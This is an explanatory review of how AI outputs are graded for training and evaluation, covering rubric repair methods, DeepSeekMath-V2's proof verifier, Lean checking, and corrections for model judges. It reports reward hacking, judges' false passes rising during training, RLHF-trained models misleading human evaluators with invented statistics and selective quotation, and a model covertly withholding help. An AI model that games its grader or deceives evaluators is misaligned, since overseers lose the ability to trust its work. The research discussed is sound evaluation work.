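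The failure rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33% when Opus 5 decided, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore better for comparing rubrics under fixed conditions than for estimating how many are unsafe. It also involves no training, and its attacker reads the rubric, so it can show that a loophole exists but not how soon a policy would find it from scores alone.

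*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and another confirms the flaw. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. This continues for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair.

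The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Averaged over nine sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, the figure fell from 77.1% to 71.7%.

Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small policies, but the benefit varied. On a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 24.3% with repaired rubrics and 18.2% with unrepaired ones, while Qwen3-4B's was 42.4% and 41.7%. GPT-4.1 judged these results, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini graded answers during the repairs, so the two could share a bias. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect, and it consists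 mainly of gains that remain after adjusting for length and formatting. They compare finished models, but tracking a gold judge's score during training would show more directly whether the repairs prevent a late decline.

### Updating the rubric during training

Repairing a rubric before training can cover only the exploits that an attacker thought of. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubrics as the policy changes. GPT-4.1, which can see the rubric, first writes a reference answer to each prompt. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the judge finds that the policy has exploited a criterion, it rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition gets no reward. If it finds no exploit, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

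For instance, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. After the judge was given the reference, it added a rule that the script had to be a broadcast script, not a program.

Li, Song and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini 3 Pro compared the policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4.1. Under ordinary rubric-based RL, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With updated rubrics, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs. This comparison favours the method, because the references also guided the training. But the win rate also rose from 16% at the start to 69% against answers from Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no part in training.

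The gains hold under a judge that never supplied the reward. People approved 199 of 200 reference answers and agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploits. Agreement was only 67% when the judge worked without a reference answer. These checks support the repairs, but they don't show whether people would prefer the trained policy's answers.

Updating the rubrics made each training step 41% slower. The runs may also have been too short to test whether repairs can keep up with a policy. Each prompt recurs about every 94 steps, and a revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt recurs, so training used only about two revisions of each rubric in 300 steps. A mistaken prohibition would do more harm than an ordinary bad criterion because it cancels the whole reward.

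### From written answers to agents

All of these experiments trained models with 32 billion parameters or fewer to write answers to prompts, and Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens. An agent may work for hours and produce code, files and a long transcript, so the step numbers and percentages above are poor guides to results in agent training.

The argument about selection should apply here too, because it requires only that attempts differ in ways that sway the judge. Some of the judges' errors also apply, since Peng and colleagues found that judges of coding transcripts accept partial evidence too. GPT-6 Astra may be a real case, because its training grader rated covertly withholding help above openly refusing, though the grader's role is unproven.

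Agents can also produce some of the evidence that the judge reads, although developers can check it by running the code, which isn't possible with medical advice. Each attempt costs more, so an agent may get fewer chances to find a bias in the judge by accident. A stronger model may need fewer attempts, since it can sometimes guess what a grader rewards, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's hidden tests.

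Rubric Dropout would be the easiest of the remedies to apply to agents, because it changes only how the reward is added up. It would need an exception for criteria such as "does not delete the user's files", which should count at every step. Rubric Armor and CARE would take much more effort, because each task would need a complete but flawed piece of work from the attacker and a complete, sound one as the reference.

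## Training a model against a judge of mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good way to test whether checking a model judge's criticisms makes the judge a better source of reward. A proof written in ordinary prose has no unit tests, and rewarding only the final answer doesn't help much, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and many problems have no final answer. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a system in which a model judge has to name the faults behind each grade, and a second judge checks whether those faults are real.

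### A judge that has to point to the fault

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls the first judge a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and lists any faults. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a short faulty proof of a true theorem, which illustrates the verifier's task. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative for such x. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the claimed product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A good verifier would score the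 proof 0 and identify the factorisation as the error.

To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of them. The verifier then graded the same proofs for a reward of

reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the verifier gave its list of faults and its score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

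A verifier could earn this reward in full while reporting an invented fault. For instance, it could score the example 0, as an expert would, but report that the proof ignores values of x below −1, which the theorem doesn't cover. Experts therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses as well, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

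The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied part of the reward. The verifier's scores became no more accurate. That isn't surprising, because the meta-verifier checks only the faults that the verifier reports. It can reject a reported fault that isn't real, but it doesn't look for faults that the verifier missed, so it does little to prevent false passes.

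### Rewarding the prover for honesty

The prover, the model that learns to write proofs, also has to grade itself. After each proof it writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives its own score. Its reward is

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment).

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment term is (1 − |prover's score − verifier's score|) multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the prover's analysis. The table gives the most the prover can earn in several cases, assuming full marks from the meta-verifier.

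| Proof | Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor error, which the verifier finds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor error, which the verifier finds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier finds | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier finds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal error, which the verifier misses | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

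A prover that admits a fatal error the verifier also finds receives a reward of 0.24 instead of 0. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so a prover that admits a fatal error the verifier misses loses 0.24. The formula also doesn't encourage the prover to express doubt. If proofs of some kind pass 60% of the time, the prover gets the highest average reward by rating every one of them 1.

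DeepSeek shows the prover the grading instructions instead of keeping the rubric hidden. This is probably less risky here than in the medical experiments, where policies could gain points by adding material. The main criterion here is that every step is correct and clearly justified, and the honest way to meet it is to prove the theorem. The instructions also close an obvious loophole by giving no credit for citing a published result unless the answer proves that result too. Mistakes by the verifier are a larger danger than letting the prover see the instructions.

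### From expert grades to automatic labels

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to learn from. At first experts graded them with the help of the verifier's analyses. Shao and colleagues then automated the work:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. When an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier checks it m times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
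3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets a 1. In any other case the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures.

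As with repeated votes on a rubric, extra checks don't help with faults that the verifier can't detect. Suppose that among 100 flawed proofs, 95 have a fault that each check catches 20% of the time, and five have a fault that the verifier always misses. After eight checks, about 21 of the proofs would still look correct, and after 64, only the five would. Those five would be labeled 1, so the next verifier would learn to accept them, and the prover would receive full reward for making the same mistake again.

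The prover and verifier are fairly likely to share blind spots because they are so closely related. In each round, the prover starts as a copy of the verifier, and from the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the abilities of both. A verifier from another company might miss different faults, but the training loop doesn't include one.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) gives an example of an error shared by provers and judges from different companies. One of its algebra problems asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models invented a property to make the proof work, and nearly every frontier judge gave the result 0.9 out of 1, while human graders gave it 0. Both the provers and the judges had apparently assumed the statement was true. DeepSeek's training problems would seldom expose this weakness, since competitions rarely ask for proofs of false statements.

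### The competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones based on the reported faults, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both results reach the gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

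The experts appear to have been DeepSeek's own, and Shao and colleagues don't mention blinding. The experts' grades are still better evidence than the paper's comparison on 91 in-house problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the final verifier graded that comparison and the model had been trained to score well with a verifier from the same line.

The paper gives no false-pass rate, but it reports that the proofs of the 20 fully solved problems, out of 24, passed all 64 checks, and that the model typically identified the real faults in its other proofs. If none of the four incomplete proofs passed every check, experts found no false passes among the 20 that did, though the true false-pass rate could still be as high as 14%. Passing all 64 checks is also a much stricter test than the single score that seems to have supplied the reward in training.

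The expert grades show that training against this judge produced a model that writes good proofs. But they come from the finished model's best work, so they can't show whether its ordinary proofs had started to get worse late in training, as answers did in several of the rubric experiments.

Later work supports strict acceptance rules. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained another model with a meta-verification reward and accepted a proof only if all eight checks passed it. The model's F1 score was 82.1, well above GPT-5.5's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring unanimous votes improves precision, while a majority vote improves recall. Precision probably matters more when the grader supplies the reward. The same paper found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the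 cost. However, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had tried three smaller or cheaper judges and rejected them as too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs.

### Why a proof may be easier to judge

Experts mostly agree on whether a proof is valid. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% in competitions with pass-or-fail grading. By comparison, agreement among the safety researchers who compared research proposals started at 53%.

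A second judge can also check a reported fault in a proof. For example, it can check the complaint about the factorisation by substituting x = 0 into both sides. This takes less skill than finding the error, which is why a meta-verifier is useful. A second judge has much less evidence to use when checking a maintainer's complaint that a patch is badly organised, or a researcher's doubt that a technique will generalise.

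However, graders agree less when they give partial credit. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions out of 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76, higher than that of any of the 20 models tested. To give DeepSeek's middle score of 0.5, a grader must also judge how much an omission matters.

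Experts may also agree less on more advanced mathematics. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts assessing answers on graduate-level graph theory had a kappa of only 0.52–0.57. A model judge agreed with each expert about as well as they agreed with each other (0.48–0.64). DeepSeek's results come from competition problems, where experts are most likely to agree.

### What Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

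A proof that passes 64 checks by DeepSeek's verifier is probably right, while one that passes Lean's kernel is right, so nobody needs to measure an agreement rate for the kernel. Developers who use Lean for reward still have to check more than whether the code compiles, because code can compile with an unproved step in it. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) recommends auditing the axioms behind each accepted proof.

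DeepSeek's approach doesn't require anyone to translate the proof into code, but translation has become much easier. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that Seed-Prover had already solved five of the six IMO problems with formal proofs in 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned a five-year project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. AI did the work in 11 days. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for a person to read. The non-profit that develops the language confirmed the proof the next day.

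### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. Many had no Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems (34%) with checkable code. The figure in the repository is about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative said about 50% of the results were released without full verification. These figures measure different things. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

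A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no Lean proofs of their main results, since OpenAI could otherwise have kept those results and rewritten the text.

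Seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but these are only the ones that came to light almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland is concerned about the half or more that lack Lean verification. A person or a model judge can easily miss a wrong sign on one page of a long paper, but Lean's kernel would reject it.

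### What a reader still has to judge

Lean checks the proof of the statement as coded, so someone has to check that the statement is the intended one. If a translator wrote "x is at least 1" instead of "x is at least −1" in the polynomial theorem, Lean would accept a proof of the weaker result. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), Buzzard opposed trusting AI to formalise definitions. The benchmark that Lean's developers run sensibly combines careful review of submitted problems with a program that checks the solutions.

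OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow shows why this division is needed. Lean confirms the proof's logic, but according to Superinteressante, mathematicians still debate whether it answers the original question.

The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty polynomial proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. Lean accepted that proof, although the written one was still wrong.

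Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's text, not that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replies in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

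This limits Lean as a source of reward for written proofs. If a developer had a model translate each proof into Lean and rewarded the proofs that compiled, a faulty written proof would earn reward whenever the translator fixed its errors. DeepSeek's verifier grades the text that people will read, so it can still be useful for theorems that Lean has already confirmed.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, according to Infobae, and only one was formally verified. Scientific American reports that an earlier OpenAI result was less novel than it had seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Mathematicians had mixed reactions to the quality of the writing in the October release. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts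 AI slop and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

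## What the cases show about cost, reliability and gaming

The seven cases differ in who grades, what the graders see and how much each grade costs. The table has separate rows for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the two benchmarks of finished work.

| Case | Who grades | What they see | Time or money per item | Agreement | Known or likely ways to fool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed tests | Maintainers | The issue and the patch, but not who wrote it | Not published | Not published (they accepted 68% of merged human patches) | Code that promises a speed gain and has none |
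| Suspected cheating | Model monitors, then several people | The transcript | Not published | Not published (in a separate test, the best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking) | New kinds of cheating, quiet underperformance |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | Unlabelled deliverables | 109 minutes for the first grading | 71% | Polished formatting |
| RLI | Trained evaluators | The agent's and the professional's files, labelled | 11 minutes | 94% on accept or reject | Attractive images that hide missing work |
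| PaperBench | A model, o3-mini | The paper, one criterion and the relevant files | $66 per submission | F1 of 0.83 with human grades | Copied results, misleading documentation |
| TASTE | AI safety researchers | Short research proposals | 10 minutes per proposal | 53% before discussion, 77% on the final pairs | Proposals that suit the group's shared tastes |
| Rubric training | A model such as GPT-4o-mini | The answer and the rubric | One grading for each of about 16 answers per prompt | Macro F1 of 0.75–0.80 with experts | Partial claims, self-praise, extra length |
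| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier and a meta-verifier | The proof, without a reference solution | Up to 64 checks per proof | DeepSeek gives no figure | Errors that the prover and verifier share |

The agreement column mixes several measures, so a higher number doesn't mean a better grader. METR asked its maintainers how long they would have needed to write each patch themselves, but it hasn't published how long they took to review the patches. Comparing the two would show whether checking an agent's patch saves a maintainer any time.

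### When graders agree

Graders agree most when they can look the answer up. PaperBench's judge did far better at judging whether results matched the paper than whether code was correct. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar split when two model judges graded the same research reports. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that required critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those that required a list or depth of coverage.

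In a test on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's reliability as a judge varied with what it was judging. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy. It detected 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A language model generated the conversations and labels, so these figures are only a rough guide. A judge that rarely detects excess length is a bad choice for training, because training tends to make answers longer.

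Graders also agree more when the work is bad, because bad work is easy to recognise. The RLI and GDPval figures come from 2025 models, so they probably overstate how well the same graders would agree on work from newer models.

Task size may also affect whether reviewers accept AI patches. Maintainers accepted some of them in METR's blind review, where the original human patches changed about 17 lines on average. Reviewers accepted none in METR's August 2025 study, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines. The two studies used different reviewers and criteria, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

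Expertise helps graders find faults, but experts still often disagree. GDPval's professionals, who had 14 years' experience on average, disagreed on 29% of comparisons. Part of what looks like expertise is knowing a local standard, such as how a particular course awards marks. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark university chemistry answers against a rubric, and it matched the human marks on 78.0% of criteria, or 80.7% when given five marked examples. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on marked answers from that course.

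### Dividing a budget between tasks and raters

People can't grade enough answers for training. One of the rubric experiments scored about a million answers, which would take one person about 83 years of full-time work at ten minutes each. Human grading is possible for measurement but expensive, and evaluators have to decide whether to pay for more tasks or more opinions on each task.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology published at a conference in 2026, simulated this choice. The simulator has a budget of N × K ratings, with K ratings for each of N items. It draws the human ratings from distributions fitted to real datasets in which many people labelled the same items. Model A answers as the human population does, while model B's answers include some noise. The researchers varied N and K to find the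 smallest budget at which a significance test could detect that A was better.

The best split between the number of items and the ratings per item depended mainly on the measure used. One measure, accuracy, was how often a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer. Another, total variation, compared the full spread of answers. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget when noise made up 30% of model B's answers, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

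| What people labelled | Accuracy | Full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive comments, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two ratings per item usually worked best for measuring accuracy. The exception was a task with 12 possible labels, which made the most common answer hard to identify from a few ratings. For measuring the full spread of ratings, the best design for toxic comments used only about eight items with 120 ratings each.

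Korn and Welty's summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), says that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item. That holds for measuring the full spread of opinion, but the table doesn't support it for measuring accuracy, for which the summary itself recommends more items. The paper's confidence intervals also conflict with its significance tests. For the full spread, the intervals were narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item.

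Other studies disagree about the value of extra ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

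Real raters also grade many items each, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. The original simulator ignored this. In the follow-up *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings but kept each batch of comments with the people who had rated it. The number of ratings needed to compare accuracy on toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500. The same problem applies to METR's study, where one maintainer reviewed every pytest patch, so adding more patches wouldn't have averaged out that person's strictness.

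Neither study used capability tasks, which probably matters. The simulator makes model B worse by the same proportion on every item, so a few items can represent the rest, but an agent may do one coding task perfectly and fail completely on the next. The simulator also draws K answers from each model for every item, which for an agent would mean K separate runs of each task.

Most capability benchmarks report an average pass rate, and for that the trade-off is simple:

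variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / N + (variance between raters) / (N × K).

With N × K fixed, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so one rating per task is best if tasks cost nothing. They usually cost a lot. If a new task costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per task is

K = √(c × variance between raters / variance between tasks).

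Professionals took about 60 times as long to produce an RLI project as evaluators took to review one. At that ratio, RLI's three evaluators per project would be about right if disagreement between evaluators added 15% as much variance as differences between projects did.

### Correcting a model judge with human checks

A model judge is much cheaper than a person, and evaluators can allow for its errors if people check some of its verdicts. The checks give two rates. Let t be the share of good work that the judge passes, and f the share of bad work that it passes (the false-pass rate). If g is the share of all the work that is good, the judge's observed pass rate is

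p = g × t + (1 − g) × f,

and solving for g gives

g = (p − f) / (t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting a model judge's pass rate for the judge's measured errors. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge passes 50% of an agent's runs, and human checks show that it passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. The estimated true pass rate is then (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 43%.

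The raw score is too high here, but the same judge would score a stronger agent too low. If 90% of an agent's runs were good, the judge would pass only 83% of all the runs. Uncorrected scores therefore make the gap between two agents look smaller than it is.

The corrected figure is only as precise as the human sample behind it. In the example, 200 randomly chosen human checks give a margin of about ±7 points, however many runs the judge grades. An evaluator could get the same margin without the judge by reporting the human pass rate on those 200 runs. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, none of the judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

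A better method uses both sources directly. It starts from the people's pass rate on the sample and adjusts for how unusual the sample looks to the judge:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate on the sample).

Here λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance, about 0.69 in the example. If the human-checked sample happens to be easy, the judge's pass rate on it will be higher than its overall rate, and the formula lowers the estimate. This cuts the margin to ±5 points, which would take about 385 human checks without a judge. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, as is often the case with the newest models, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

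### Why the correction fails after training

One practical advantage of the first formula is that evaluators can measure the judge's two rates once and reuse them for every later model, as long as the rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that they do, because evaluators normally keep the same judge and prompt.

Training against the judge can raise its false-pass rate, because the policy is rewarded when the judge passes failed work. For example, an agent could get no better during training but learn what the judge overlooks, so that the false-pass rate rises from 20% to 50%.

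| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 43% | 43% |
| Judge's false-pass rate | 20% | 50% |
| Judge's observed pass rate | 50% | 67% |
| Corrected with the old rates | 43% | 67% |
| Corrected with new human checks | 43% | 43% |

The old correction turns no progress at all into a gain of 24 points, which is even more misleading than the 17-point rise in the raw score. (The corrected and raw figures match at 67% because, at that level, the old false passes and false fails would have cancelled out.)

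Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting a real judge's scores with the same error rates for two models can make the comparison between them less accurate. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered the same biology exam questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well for Qwen (t − f was 0.38) but hardly at all for Gemma (0.09). When Fiedler used human-checked answers from each model separately, in the method with the weight λ, Gemma came out ahead, but by 14 or 15 points rather than 4.8.

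Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training. The rubric experiments come closer to a before-and-after comparison. As a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader, a growing share of the new credits GPT-4o-mini gave were wrong.

Evaluators therefore need new human checks on the trained model's own work, and may need more of them than before. In the example, the judge's ability to separate good from bad work has fallen from 0.70 to 0.40. With 200 new checks, the first formula would have a margin of ±15 points, while the human verdicts alone would give ±7. Combining them with the judge's scores, using the method with the weight λ, would only narrow the margin to ±6.

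### Whether people are harder to fool

All of this treats people's verdicts as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training a model for human approval affects those verdicts. The models are old and small (about 7 billion parameters), but the experiment measured people's errors before and after the model's training, which none of the seven cases did.

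In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The researchers already knew the right answers and had a full set of tests for the programs. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and the researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

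People were too slow to supply the reward directly, so Wen and colleagues used stand-ins. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, since a pilot had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

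| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in points | False-pass rate before training | False-pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of the questions, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

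The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to support them with invented statistics or selective quotation. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), which suggests they were not making less effort. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

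The time limit is the main reason for caution. At a normal reading speed, 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes, so nobody could have read a whole passage in three. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a GDPval expert who spends an hour or more on a comparison. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and the programming result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

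The later rubric experiments, from 2026, suggest that model judges have the same weakness. Other later work suggests that people with better access to the work can judge it better than a model can. On RLI, people rejected most of the GPT-5.5 projects that an automated judge had accepted. The comparison shows that people were the better judges, but GPT-5.5 had presumably not trained against those evaluators, so it doesn't show that they would stay better if a model were trained against them.

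People can't grade a million answers, so a policy also gets far less practice at gaming their judgement. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because a policy can learn to mislead people who have never rewarded it. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did this after training on imitations of human judgement.

The researchers also tried to detect the deception from the models' internal activations, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

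### Combining tests, a judge and people

Each kind of grader misses different things, so evaluators could apply both the tests and a model judge to every run, then have people review a random sample and every run on which the tests and the judge disagree. A run that failed the tests would count as a success only if a person overruled them. People need to be able to do this because tests can be too strict, as OpenAI's audits found.

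In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 runs are good. The tests pass 95% of the good runs and 40% of the bad ones. The judge passes 90% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the tests.

| Tests | Judge | Good runs | Bad runs | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 342 | 48 | 10% at random |
| Pass | Fail | 38 | 192 | All |
| Fail | Pass | 18 | 72 | All |
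| Fail | Fail | 2 | 288 | 10% at random |

People would review 388 of the 1,000 runs. If each review takes an hour and costs $100, and the judge costs $5 a run, the total is about $44,000, compared with $100,000 for reviewing every run. At PaperBench's prices ($1,200 for a human grading and $66 for the judge), the total would again be about 44% of the cost of full review. Writing the tests and rubrics would be extra.

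If the reviewers make no mistakes, about 43 bad runs still count as passes, down from 240 with the tests alone. The evaluators can use the random sample to estimate roughly how many of these runs there are, but not to identify them. The sample also lets them estimate the overall pass rate to within about 4 percentage points.

To estimate only that overall figure, it would be better to spread the 388 reviews at random over all the runs and combine them with the automatic verdicts, which would give a margin of about 2 points. Reviewing disagreements is worth the money when individual verdicts matter, such as when a team wants to merge the code or find broken tests.

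The example assumes that the tests and the judge make unrelated errors. This is optimistic, because both may accept code that behaves correctly but is badly organised. In the worst case, every bad run that the judge passes also passes the tests, so the number of bad runs accepted by both rises from 48 to 120, and no disagreement would draw attention to them.

Training could produce the same rise if it increased the judge's false-pass rate from 20% to 50%. Bad runs would then make up 26% of the runs that both graders passed, up from 12%. A 10% sample would include about 40 runs passed by both graders before training and 46 after, too few to detect this change reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting it, people would have to check about 125 such runs before training and another 125 after. The reviewers' verdicts shouldn't feed into the reward, or the policy will start to learn the reviewers'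 weaknesses too.

Rare cheats are also likely to go undetected. If ten of the 1,000 runs used a trick that fooled both automatic graders, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Reviewers who did draw one would need the transcript to spot the trick, because the finished work might look fine.

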